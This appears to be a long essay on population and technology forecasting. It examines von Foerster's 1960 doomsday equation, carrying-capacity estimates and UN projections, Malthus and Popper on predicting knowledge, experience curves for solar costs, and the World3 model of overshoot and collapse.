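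Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical error was about 7 per cent. When t reaches 2026.87, the denominator is zero and the population is infinite. That decimal corresponds to 13 November 2026, which would also have been von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes Cohen calling the date a joke. Cohen also points to the margin of error in the paper, which is 5.5 years either way. The fit really put the singularity somewhere between May 2021 and May 2032.

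The table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions, and gives the yearly growth that the formula implies.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Growth implied by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 2.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% |

Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, judges the formula right until the 1990s, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993. The growth rates suggest that it went wrong earlier. According to Hart (2026), in *News just in*, the population doubled from 4 billion in 1974 to 8 billion in 2022, an average growth of 1.4 per cent a year. The formula's growth rate was already 1.9 per cent in 1974 and was twice the actual average by 1993. Its population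 figures for 1960 and 1974 were too low because the post-war population was growing faster than the curve. By 1993 the curve had caught up and matched the actual population, but its growth rate was too high by a factor of about two, so it was about to overshoot.

Anyone in 1960 could have worked out that the population must leave the curve within a few decades, because the formula eventually requires people to reproduce faster than they can. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a theoretical maximum for human population growth of about 3 per cent a year, which the formula required of the whole world by the end of 1993. A few countries have exceeded that rate for a time, so the limit isn't exact, but a slightly higher one would soon be passed too. On 1 January 2026 the formula gives about 205 billion people, doubling in just over five months, which is less than the length of a pregnancy. Even then,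 the world would be only about as crowded as Bangladesh. But nobody could have predicted from reproductive biology whether famine, war or smaller families would be responsible for the change, or whether it would start in 1965 or 1995.

Population growth peaked in the 1960s and then slowed as families became smaller. Hart reports that women had an average of five children in 1960 and have 2.2 now, while annual births have fallen from 32 to 16 per 1,000 people. Lehman and colleagues attribute the change to several developments that came at about the same time. Fewer children died, so parents needed fewer births. Women had new contraceptives and were moving into paid work, and jobs increasingly required an education, which was a reason to have children later. Replacement fertility is the level at which each generation just replaces itself, about 2.1 children per woman where few children die.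 Among countries with at least 10 million people, fertility is below replacement in none of those where adults average less than seven years of schooling, and in all but one of those where they average more than eleven. This is a correlation, and income and energy use show similar patterns, so schooling may not explain all of the difference.

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the article, whose last section discusses how to get people to have fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues propose a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculate that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half, or the average family to slightly more than two children. Both reductions have now more or less happened. They expected this to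 be extraordinarily difficult, and mention legislation and heavy taxes on large families as suggestions. China did use coercion on a vast scale, but fertility also fell steeply in countries that did not.

### How seriously did they mean it?

The article is full of jokes. It extrapolates the curve backwards to date "Adam", when the population was one, and gets 200 billion years ago, several times the age of the universe as then estimated. It also mentions emigration into space as a remedy, with regret that the travellers will get no re-entry permit.

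Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and says his purpose was to show that a fixed model of such a system is hopeless, and that people should act on population growth instead of waiting for finite resources to limit it. Rocha was responding to Javier Birchenall's retrospective, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", which *Science* published shortly before the predicted date. Rocha says Birchenall credits the paper's modelling and early successes and describes its failure, but misses the irony. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, calls the estimate "dead wrong" but notes that its authors correctly expected ingenuity to keep most of the world fed.

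Although parts of the paper are ironic, it also argues, apparently in earnest, that the prediction had been converging. With the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the uncertainty was down to about ten years, and the extrapolation went only 4 per cent beyond the last data point. The 4 per cent figure is correct in years, but over that period the extrapolated population rises from 3 billion to infinity. The convergence is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all these imaginary forecasters would have been extending the same acceleration, and none of their forecasts tested whether it would continue.

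The population may not have followed this curve for the full two thousand years. The estimates that Bradshaw and colleagues compiled are close to the formula's figure for 1700 (592 million against 580 million) but far above it for the year 1000 (323 million against 187 million). Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, with the singularity in 2030. Growth before 1700 was slower and followed a different form.

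Yakovenko also proposes a new curve for the present century, which replaces the singularity with a peak, again in 2030. The UN expects the population to keep growing for half a century after that. For the population to peak in 2030, annual growth would have to fall from tens of millions of people to zero within about four years, which is hard to imagine without a catastrophe.

### One equation, two signs

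Lehman and colleagues try to fit the whole of human history into one framework. In its simplest form, growth per head is

(1/N) dN/dt = r + sN

where r is the growth rate of a very small population and s measures how additional people affect growth. If s is zero, growth is exponential. A negative s gives the logistic curve, and a positive s gives a runaway curve much like von Foerster's.

They divide the human past into three phases. In the first, weapons and fire turned our ancestors from the prey of large predators into their competitors. In the second, farming turned plants and animals that people had only eaten into partners whose numbers grew with ours, and s became positive. This phase lasted about 12,000 years, with interruptions such as the fourteenth-century plague. In the third, which began in the mid-1960s, people limited their fertility and s became negative. If the present trend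 continues, the population will level out at between 10 and 12 billion sometime in the next century.

This description explains how Pearl and von Foerster could both be wrong. Pearl had the sign of s wrong for the 1920s, while von Foerster and colleagues had it right until it changed a few years after they published. But the simple equation doesn't determine when s will change. Lehman and colleagues call the change in the 1960s unexpected, and another would make their projection of 10 to 12 billion wrong, just as that one did von Foerster's forecast for 2026. They allow for this, noting that fertility below replacement could make the population shrink.

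### A peak of 12 billion and a sustainable 2.5 billion

Bradshaw and colleagues fitted the same kind of straight line to yearly population figures from 1800 to 2023. They describe their study as the first to examine how population growth depends on population size at the global scale, although Lehman and colleagues had plotted the same two quantities five years earlier. From 1800 to 1949, growth per head rose with population. From 1950 to 1961, there was no clear relationship. Since 1962, growth per head has fallen as population has risen, and the line for this period accounts for 95 per cent of the variation.

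The line for this last period starts at about 2.85 per cent a year for a population near zero and drops by about 0.24 percentage points for every additional billion people. It reaches zero at about 12 billion people, or between 11.7 and 12.4 billion given the uncertainty of the fit. Bradshaw and colleagues expect the population to reach that size between 2067 and 2076.

The dates are puzzling because a logistic population approaches its ceiling ever more slowly and never reaches it. Following the fitted line year by year from 8.1 billion in 2023 gives about 10.7 billion in the early 2070s and 11.3 billion in 2100, with the population still rising.

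The close fit is also weaker evidence than it seems. The population has grown every year since 1962, so plotting growth against population is almost the same as plotting it against time. Plotting growth against anything else that rose steadily over those sixty years, such as the average time girls spend at school, would probably also give a close fit. A deer herd that rises and falls several times allows a much better test, because ecologists can see whether growth recovers when numbers drop. The world's population has not dropped since 1962, so nobody has seen whether birth rates would recover if it did.

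Bradshaw and colleagues derive their sustainable population of 2.5 billion from the earlier period, 1800 to 1949. They take the highest growth rate in those years, 1.1 per cent in 1929–30, and calculate a corresponding population of 2.47 billion. (The world had only about 2.1 billion people at the time, so the figure seems to come from the fitted line rather than a count.) They reason that additional people helped the population grow up to this size, and that beyond it this no longer held.

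It isn't obvious why this should be the number the Earth can sustain. The calculation uses no information about soil, water, fuel or climate, and people in 1930 were already burning coal and oil. The result also depends on where the period ends. Over the whole record, the growth rate peaked in 1962–63, when the population was over 3 billion, so the same rule would give that number instead.

Bradshaw and colleagues support their estimate with a second one based on the ecological footprint, which converts consumption and waste into the area of productive land needed to supply and absorb them. The world uses the equivalent of 1.7 Earths. If the target is half an Earth, leaving the rest as a margin, the current population of 8 billion is 3.4 times the sustainable number, and 2.35 billion people could live at today's average footprint. A target of 0.7 Earths would give 3.3 billion, and one whole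 Earth 4.7 billion. The two estimates match, at about 2.5 billion, only because Bradshaw and colleagues chose half an Earth as the target.

### The comment and the reply

Phillip Haubrock published a comment on the paper with seven objections. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) answered them in July in *Reply to comment on ‘Global human population has surpassed Earth’s sustainable carrying capacity’*. The central objection is that slowing population growth since the 1960s fits the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow, and so is not a sign of an ecological limit.

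Bradshaw and colleagues reply that the demographic transition describes a pattern but does not explain it, and that prosperity does not reliably produce small families. In the Indian state of Kerala, women had about 1.8 children each by 1991, although incomes were modest. In oil-rich Saudi Arabia, the average was 5.8 between 1980 and 2000.

These cases do count against a simple link between income and family size. But the reply itself attributes Kerala's low fertility to education, public health services and women's empowerment, none of which is a shortage of resources. The original paper also reports that life expectancy rose throughout the period of slowing growth, and that growth slowed fastest in the wealthier regions. A deer population running short of food would show neither pattern. Bradshaw and colleagues answer that among people the feedback can work indirectly, for example through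 the cost of raising children or how crowded people feel. It can, but if every reason for having fewer children counts as feedback from population size, it is hard to see what evidence could contradict the theory.

Haubrock also objects that a logistic model does not suit a population whose circumstances keep changing, and that total world population is a poor proxy for density. The reply is that such models are meant to summarize a net effect without specifying its causes, and that separate fits for seven regions add up to a similar ceiling, between 10.9 and 14.9 billion. The largest share, 3.2 to 5.2 billion, is for sub-Saharan Africa, where growth began to slow only in 2010, so the fit for that region relies on about thirteen years of data.

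On other points the two sides are closer than the tone of the reply suggests. Bradshaw and colleagues had found that temperature, emissions and the footprint all rise with population. They now agree that two rising quantities can be correlated by accident, and say they never offered these correlations as proof of cause. They also agree that defining a "sustainable" capacity involves value judgements. They say the choice of half an Earth as the target does not matter, because the present population is too large for any target below one Earth. If one accepts the footprint accounts, this is a fair defence of the paper's title, but not of the figure of 2.5 billion.

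They also deny inferring from slowing growth that humanity has exceeded its carrying capacity. If so, the claim in the title depends mainly on the footprint and other evidence that people are running down natural stocks, and the population curve adds little. Flinders University's press release for the study, *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point*, presents 2.5 billion as the truly sustainable population, but adds that the study "does not predict sudden collapse".

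In 2026, a different model produced headlines about a population collapse. Gizmodo's *The Global Population Could Crash by 2064, New Model Suggests* explains that the crash follows if a catastrophe cuts the carrying capacity to around 2 billion now. Any logistic model will produce a steep decline if the carrying capacity is suddenly set to a quarter of the population. The model shows what would happen after such a catastrophe but gives no reason to expect one.

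### Counting births and deaths

Demographers at the UN and elsewhere project population without using a carrying capacity, K. They divide each country's population by age and sex, apply a death rate to each group, and move the survivors up in age. They calculate births from the number of women of each age and the birth rate at that age, add migrants, and repeat for the next period. Lehman and colleagues quote a description of this method as "straightforward bookkeeping".

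The bookkeeping can represent a population that stops growing and then shrinks, which a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling cannot. The UN expects China's population to fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). Bradshaw and colleagues' curve for eastern and south-eastern Asia, which includes China, instead levels off at between 2.3 and 2.9 billion.

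The method has a good record over a few decades. Bradshaw and colleagues report that UN projections between 1970 and 2020 differed from later revisions by only 1 or 2 per cent, whereas the doomsday formula was more than 200 per cent too high by 2020. UN projections are accurate over such periods partly because most people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born, as have nearly all the women who will be having children by then. Errors for individual countries also partly cancel in the world total. Neither advantage lasts, because most people who will be alive in 2100 have not been born yet, and their number depends on decisions about having children that nobody has made yet.

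The United Nations (2024) projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, 700 million fewer than it had expected a decade earlier. This is the latest UN revision, published in July 2024, and Our World in Data (2026) still featured it in August 2026.

The UN's probability of a peak this century rose from about 30 to 80 per cent over the same decade, which shows how much ten years of births can change the outlook for the rest of the century. The rise does not by itself show that the first figure was a bad forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster's 30 per cent estimates can later climb to 80 per cent in as many as three cases out of eight, since 30 is three-eighths of 80.

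Projections of world population differ widely even for the next few decades. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick published a model in which the population peaks at only 9.0 billion in 2056, as reported in 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They think world fertility may have fallen below replacement in 2026 for the first time in history. In their data, fertility is trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off in any of them, even among poorer and less educated people, whose larger families used to keep the average up. The US Census Bureau expects about 10.23 billion people in 2060, according to Vesti.az's *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж* (2026). The gap between the two projections for 2060 is at least 1.2 billion people, far more than the 1 or 2 per cent by which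 the UN's past projections have been off.

Most of the disagreement is about whether fertility will keep falling, which past data cannot show because no large population has been through the whole process. Stated margins of error may therefore be too narrow. In 2022 the UN gave a 95 per cent chance that the population would be between 9.4 and 10.0 billion in 2050, and between 8.9 and 12.4 billion in 2100. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right, the population in 2050 will be below 9.4 billion.

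IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) introduces a study by Samir KC of how population and education could develop in 200 countries and territories up to 2300. Over such a long period, small differences in fertility compound into large differences in population. Suppose there are 10.2 billion people in 2100, a generation takes 30 years, and replacement is 2.1 children per woman. If women have 1.8 children on average, each generation is about 14 per cent smaller than the last, and the population in 2300 is around 3.6 billion. If they have 2.3, it is nearly 19 billion. These two averages differ by half a child per woman, and the world average has fallen by that much about every twelve years since 1960. The UN's long-range scenarios, published in 2004, ranged from 2.3 billion to 36.4 billion people in 2300.

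## Whether innovation can be forecast

The world's cropland can feed between 1.4 billion and 58 billion people, depending on diet and yield, and yields depend largely on what farmers and chemists have learned to do. Anyone who predicts whether there will be a food shortage is therefore also predicting whether inventions will come in time to prevent it.

### Malthus and the race with food

In 1798 Malthus assumed that Britain had 7 million people and produced just enough food for them. He argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, as the American population had recently done, while food production could at best increase every 25 years by an amount equal to the present harvest. At those rates, Britain would have 112 million people after a century and food for 35 million. Malthus concluded that famine, disease or late marriage would instead hold the population down to what the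 land could feed.

This forecast came close to Britain's 1901 population of about 37 million only by accident. The first census, in 1801, counted more than 10 million people rather than 7 million. By 1901 Britain imported most of its wheat, wages were well above their 1798 level, and families were getting smaller.

In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), the historian Bret Devereaux calls Malthus's logic inescapable if one accepts his premises, but thinks basically all of them are a little wrong. Malthus wrote when deaths were falling and births were not, a phase that societies have so far gone through only once. Earlier populations grew so slowly that a new farming technique or trade route could leave a region with spare food for a long time. Often a plague, an invasion or another improvement arrived before the population had used up the surplus.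 More people could also mean more potters and builders, so a Roman town might have clean water from an aqueduct even if it had no more grain per head than a poorer town.

According to estimates compiled by Bradshaw and colleagues, the world's population doubled about every 800 years between 1000 and 1700. At that rate, population growth would take 110 years to cancel out a 10 per cent increase in food production.

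But slow growth fits Malthus's theory too. Hunger and disease may have kept population at a limit that rose slowly. In a 2011 paper, Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor compared societies between the years 1 and 1500 and found that those with better land and technology had denser populations but hardly higher incomes, as Malthus would have expected. His theory seems to describe the centuries before 1798 better than those that followed.

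Devereaux also forecasts that when world population peaks, at around 10.5 billion, people will very likely have more energy each than now, and that living standards will keep rising unless we do something as foolish as fighting a nuclear war. This may well be right, but it depends on continued progress in renewable energy, which earlier escapes cannot guarantee.

### Two forces

*The Malthusian–Darwinian dynamic and the trajectory of civilization*, a 2013 paper by the ecologist Jeffrey Nekola and colleagues, describes two forces that act on every population. The Malthusian force makes a population grow until it reaches a limit. The Darwinian force raises that limit through biological evolution or, in people, mostly through culture and technology. Several of these researchers had also signed the 2012 essay on physical limits, and they do not think past escapes from limits guarantee future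 ones.

There are good reasons to agree with them, because some of the escapes used up opportunities that will not come again. Farmers have already ploughed large parts of the American Great Plains and the Eurasian steppe, which were grazing land until about 150 years ago. Similarly, the most accessible coal and oil can be burned only once.

Nekola and colleagues also hold that people lack the adaptations for restraint. Falling birth rates are evidence against this. Women now have 2.2 children on average, down from five, and family size has fallen most where food is plentiful. But parents who stop at one child are seldom trying to protect the environment, and they often consume more than their grandparents did, so the claim is more plausible for consumption than for reproduction.

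The paper calls civilization "highly unpredictable" but also states what a sustainable future requires. These claims are compatible if the requirement is a bound on what is possible. We can know that a traveller needs water to cross a desert without knowing whether the traveller will get across. A claim about how people will behave as they approach a limit is harder to reconcile with unpredictability, because it is already part of a forecast.

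### Popper's argument

The best-known argument that nobody can forecast history is by the philosopher Karl Popper (1972), in *La miseria del historicismo*, the Spanish edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper's target is "historicism", the view that social science should predict the course of history by finding the laws or rhythms underneath it. In a preface written in 1957, Popper claims to refute it on strictly logical grounds:

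1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of human history.

It follows, Popper adds, that there can be no theoretical history on the model of theoretical physics.

The first premise is hard to deny in general. Artificial fertilizer and contraception have changed the world's population more than most wars have. But knowledge influences some things much more than others. No discovery will change how many people were born in 2020, which limits the number of forty-year-olds in 2060, and no invention will remove the limit on waste heat. Popper's argument allows for this, since it rules out predicting events only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. Economists can still predict what will happen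 under stated conditions. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the preface, notes that the argument is compatible with the work of researchers such as Peter Turchin, who tests mathematical models of social change against historical data without claiming to foretell the future.

Popper gives two arguments for the second premise. The informal one is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if somebody in 1957 had understood exactly how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957.

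David Gordon, in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, thinks Popper's claim that we cannot have future knowledge now is true only by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean things that people will know but that we do not know now. We therefore know none of them, but it does not follow that any such things exist. Gordon compares this to a professor who tells a class that they will not know all the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. That reason is a truism, but a student could still answer every question correctly.

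This is a fair criticism of the logic, but Gordon concedes that people have made an enormous number of discoveries that nobody anticipated, and would bet on more of them shaping the future. A forecaster therefore has to allow for unknown inventions, even if their existence is only very likely and can't be proved.

Popper's formal argument is that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it could complete the prediction only when the result had already arrived. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* connects his case with the belief that the universe is not deterministic, but the difficulty arises even without that belief. A deterministic computer can print tomorrow's result today only by doing tomorrow's calculation today. A faster computer could predict the slower one's results, but its own results would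 still be unpredicted. A society contains all its own computers and scientists, so nobody outside it can predict its future results.

All of this is about predicting discoveries in full detail, but people often know roughly what an invention will do before anyone can make it, as some did with television at the start of the twentieth century. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the wheat-eating nations would run short of bread within decades because natural nitrate fertilizer was running out, and said that chemists would have to learn to make fertilizer from the nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber managed this in the laboratory in 1909, and a factory was doing it by 1913. Synthetic nitrogen fertilizer now helps to feed about half of the world's people. Crookes was right that the world would need synthetic fertilizer and that chemists would provide it, but nobody in 1898 could have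 worked out whether a cheap process existed or how long chemists would take to find it.

The step to the conclusion is also weaker than it looks. An insurance company can predict fairly well how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. If inventions arrive as regularly, we might be able to forecast their rate, or their combined effect on the price of food, without knowing what they will be. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) likewise holds that Popper's critique goes too far.

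Later in the book, Popper answers this by distinguishing laws from trends. A law holds everywhere, whereas a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Popper writes that a trend that has persisted for hundreds or thousands of years, such as population growth, may change within a decade. The book came out a few years before the growth rate of the world's population began to fall. This should not count as a prediction, but the warning applies to the population forecast by von Foerster and colleagues.

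The insurance company also has a complete list of outcomes, since a customer either dies or does not. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, with Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, argued in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) that nobody can write such a list for evolution. Many fish have a swim bladder, a sac of gas that helps them float at a given depth. Once swim bladders existed, it became possible for a worm or a bacterium to evolve to live in one. Kauffman thinks technology works the same way. Nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver, because some depend on things people have yet to make. If we cannot list the possibilities, we cannot give each one a probability.

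A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by choosing a variable that does not depend on the list. Electricity will have a price in 2050 however people generate it, so a forecaster can assign probabilities to possible prices. The accuracy of those probabilities depends on how steady the past pattern has been and how long it continues.

### Simon's case for ingenuity

The economist Julian Simon made the most influential case for optimism in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), whose title refers to people. In Simon's theory, growing population and income make a resource scarce for a time, and its price rises. This gives inventors and businesses a reason to look for new supplies, substitutes, or ways to use less. Many fail, but eventually somebody succeeds. People end up better off than if the shortage had never occurred, because they keep the new method after it is over. Simon thought it mattered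 little that the Earth's copper is finite, because people want the service copper provides, such as carrying telephone calls, which glass fibre can also do.

The theory fits the history of nitrogen very well, and Simon won a well-known bet on metal prices against the biologist Paul Ehrlich. The theory's early steps are ordinary economics. But "eventually somebody succeeds" means that people will discover something nobody knows yet, that it will work, and that it will arrive before the shortage has done lasting harm. This is a forecast of the growth of knowledge, and Popper's argument applies to it as much as to Marx's forecast of the end of capitalism.

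Simon could reply that the theory forecasts only that solutions will arrive, not what they will be. That is reasonable, but it turns the theory into the extrapolation of a trend that has exceptions. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of energy from nuclear fusion within two decades. The reward for building a cheap fusion power station has been enormous ever since, especially in the 1970s, when oil prices rose tenfold. Seventy years after his prediction, nobody has built one. Demand motivated and funded a great deal of research, but it could not make the problem easier.

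The shortage also has to raise prices. Copper has an owner who charges for it, but for most of industrial history nobody paid to put carbon dioxide into the air. Simon's mechanism can start to work on such a problem only after governments price or restrict the activity that causes it, so optimists also need to forecast politics.

Pessimists who predict a crash from the depletion of some mineral also need to know about future innovation, because they must know that nobody will find a substitute. Popper's argument supports that prediction no more than it supports the optimists' prediction that somebody will.

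### Do innovations have to come ever faster?

Some theorists think that people will need inventions at an increasing rate, an idea that comes from research on cities. In 2007 the physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues reported that output, wages, patents, disease and crime grow more than in proportion to a city's population, probably because people in larger cities have more contact with each other. In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, Wong and Bartlett (2022) say that such quantities scale with population raised to an exponent β of about 1.2. A city twice as large therefore has about 2.3 times as much of each, or 15 per cent more per head.

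Bettencourt and colleagues turned this into an equation for growth:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

Here N is the population, Y₀ sets the scale of the resources that the city produces, R is the amount needed to maintain a person and E is the amount needed to add one. If β is more than 1, growth per head rises with population, and N goes to infinity in a finite time. The doomsday equation is the case where β is about 2 and R is zero. No city can have infinitely many people, so it must either collapse or adopt an innovation large enough to reset the equation. After a reset, N heads towards infinity again, and the time before the next reset is needed shrinks roughly as 1/N^(β−1).

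Wong and Bartlett conjecture that the internet is turning the whole world into a single city of this kind. Resets would then have to come ever faster, until people could no longer invent or learn quickly enough and civilization suffered what they call "asymptotic burnout". Missing a single reset would probably be enough to cause it. They use this to explain why we see no signs of other civilizations in space. Either civilizations burn out, or they notice where they are heading and choose stability over growth, which makes them hard to detect.

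With an exponent of 1.2, the acceleration is much gentler than the word "burnout" suggests. A tenfold increase in population shortens the interval between resets by 37 per cent. Shortening the interval tenfold would require the population to grow 100,000-fold, but demographers expect the population to peak at around 10 billion. Wong and Bartlett suggest that the exponent could rise above 2 if interactions between artificial agents came to dominate, but they call such effects speculative.

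They also state that with an exponent between 1 and 2 the intervals add up to an infinite time, so a civilization could in theory continue forever. This is correct if each cycle adds the same number of people. If each cycle doubles the population, every interval is 13 per cent shorter than the one before, and together they last less than eight times as long as the first. The conclusion therefore depends on an assumption about how much the population grows in each cycle, which the data on cities do not show.

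A more basic problem is that the equation requires growth per head to increase with population, but worldwide it has been falling since the early 1960s, even though communication has become far easier. The scaling results compare large and small cities at the same time, and may not describe what happens to one society as it grows. The point about probability still holds. If civilization must solve a series of problems in time, and has a 95 per cent chance with each, its chance of solving fourteen in a row is slightly less than half.

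Economists have better evidence that innovation is getting harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared rates of improvement with the research effort behind them. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping this up took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists found a similar pattern in crop yields. For the American economy as a whole, they found that the growth from a given research effort halves about every 13 years.

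To keep growth constant at that rate of decline, research effort has to double every 13 years, growing about 200-fold in a century. The world has roughly 9 million researchers, so it would need nearly 2 billion by then if people had to do all the work. Growth would presumably slow down well before that. But slower growth is not collapse, and a society with a falling population may not need such rapid improvement. The finding also complicates the idea that the rate of innovation can be forecast without knowing what will be invented. The progress of chips looked like a natural regularity, but it continued because companies kept spending more on it.

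### Experience curves

Even so, the cost of many technologies has been surprisingly predictable. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth every time the total number built doubled. Engineers write such an experience curve as

C = C₁x^(−w)

where x is the total number produced so far, C₁ is the cost of the first one and w measures how fast people learn. If w is 0.32, every doubling of x reduces the cost by 20 per cent. The curve makes no reference to how the improvement comes about.

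Extending a past trend is easy, so the important question is how far wrong such forecasts usually are. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured this in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), using costs for 53 technologies. They related costs to time instead of cumulative production, which gives similar results when production grows at a steady rate, as it often does. For each technology, they chose a past year, estimated the trend using only data from the preceding years, and forecast later costs. They repeated this for thousands of combinations of starting year and how far ahead they forecast, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

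In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock of typical size K. If the forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and it grows faster because the same error is added every year. It becomes the larger of the two once the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

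The table applies the formula to a technology that costs 100 now. Its cost trends down by about 10 per cent a year, as estimated from 30 years of data, and a typical yearly shock is 15 per cent. The actual cost should be within the range about two times in three.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 21 to 64 |
| 30 | 5 | 1.6 to 16 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0002 to 0.1 |

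The ten-year forecast is useful to a power grid planner. After a century, the top of the range is 500 times the bottom, even if the trend continues throughout. In Farmer and Lafond's full model, part of each shock carries over into the next year, which widens the ranges further. Once Farmer and Lafond had adjusted for how erratic each technology was, the forecast errors for very different products followed nearly the same distribution. They could therefore attach probabilities to their forecasts and show that these roughly matched the historical record.

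Farmer and Lafond's work is the strongest evidence against a sweeping reading of Popper, because they could forecast what discoveries would do to costs without knowing what engineers would discover. Their sample favours success, however, because it consists of technologies that people kept making and that clearly improved. The price of coal has had no lasting downward trend for more than a century, and nuclear power stations have become more expensive in several countries. A forecaster must also choose a technology before knowing whether its costs will fall.

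Solar power is the most important forecasting success. After inflation, the price of solar panels fell from about 106 dollars per watt in 1976 to 38 cents in 2019, or by between a fifth and a quarter for each doubling of installed capacity. Farmer and Lafond used solar panels as their main example. Panels cost roughly 80 cents a watt in 2013, so a fall of 10 per cent a year implied a price of about 30 cents in 2023. The actual price was somewhat lower.

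Official bodies did much worse. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. Capacity passed that figure in 2016 and exceeded 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The agency describes its outlooks as scenarios rather than forecasts, which partly excuses the error, but governments and companies used them to plan. Cost forecasts also underestimated progress. Rupert Way, Farmer and colleagues collected 2,905 expert projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 per cent a year and none was above 6 per cent, but costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year. A simple extrapolation would have been more accurate than nearly all of these projections.

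Extrapolating the growth of solar power in the same way would be a mistake. Solar panels produced about 7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, after their output had doubled in three years. At that rate, output would double four more times in twelve years and exceed all the electricity the world generated in 2024. Growth must slow before long unless people find very large new uses for electricity, such as heating, transport or making fuels.

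## Computer models of overshoot and collapse

An extrapolated curve for population or solar power leaves out the other trends that will eventually bend it. In 1970 Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had already built computer models of companies and cities, proposed calculating such trends together. That June he spoke to the Club of Rome, an informal group of industrialists, scientists and officials worried about the state of the world, and within weeks he had a working model of the whole planet. His colleague Dennis Meadows then led a team of seventeen that expanded it into a model called World3. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, presented the results and sold ten million copies.

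### How World3 works

World3 keeps track of five main quantities, or stocks: population, capital (factories and machines), food production, nonrenewable resources and pollution. A stock behaves like water in a tank:

new level = old level + (inflow − outflow) × time step

Births add to the population and deaths reduce it, while investment adds to capital and wear reduces it. These rates depend on other quantities in the model. Factories supply farms with tractors and fertilizer, and farms feed people. Factories and farms both pollute, and pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives. As incomes rise, people want fewer children, but only after a generation or two.

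Two of these loops produce exponential growth, since more people have more children and more factories can build more factories. In the book's best-known run, the loop that ends growth involves resources, which are used but never replenished. As the richest ores run out, mining takes a growing share of the world's capital.

An example with invented numbers shows how mining can stop or reverse industrial growth. Suppose industry invests 10 per cent of the value of its capital each year and 7 per cent wears out, so capital grows by 3 per cent. If mining ties up 30 per cent of the capital, only 70 per cent is left to produce other goods, so investment falls to 7 per cent and growth stops. If mining ties up half, investment falls to 5 per cent and capital shrinks by 2 per cent a year. Farms and hospitals that depend on industry then decline too.

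Delays cause overshoot because people keep adding to a problem before they feel its effects. If pollution grows by 3 per cent a year and people react five years after it passes a safe level, it will be 16 per cent above that level. If they react after 20 years, it will be 81 per cent above. After an overshoot, a population can drop back and settle near the limit. It is much more likely to collapse if it damages its own means of support while above it, as deer do when they overgraze their range.

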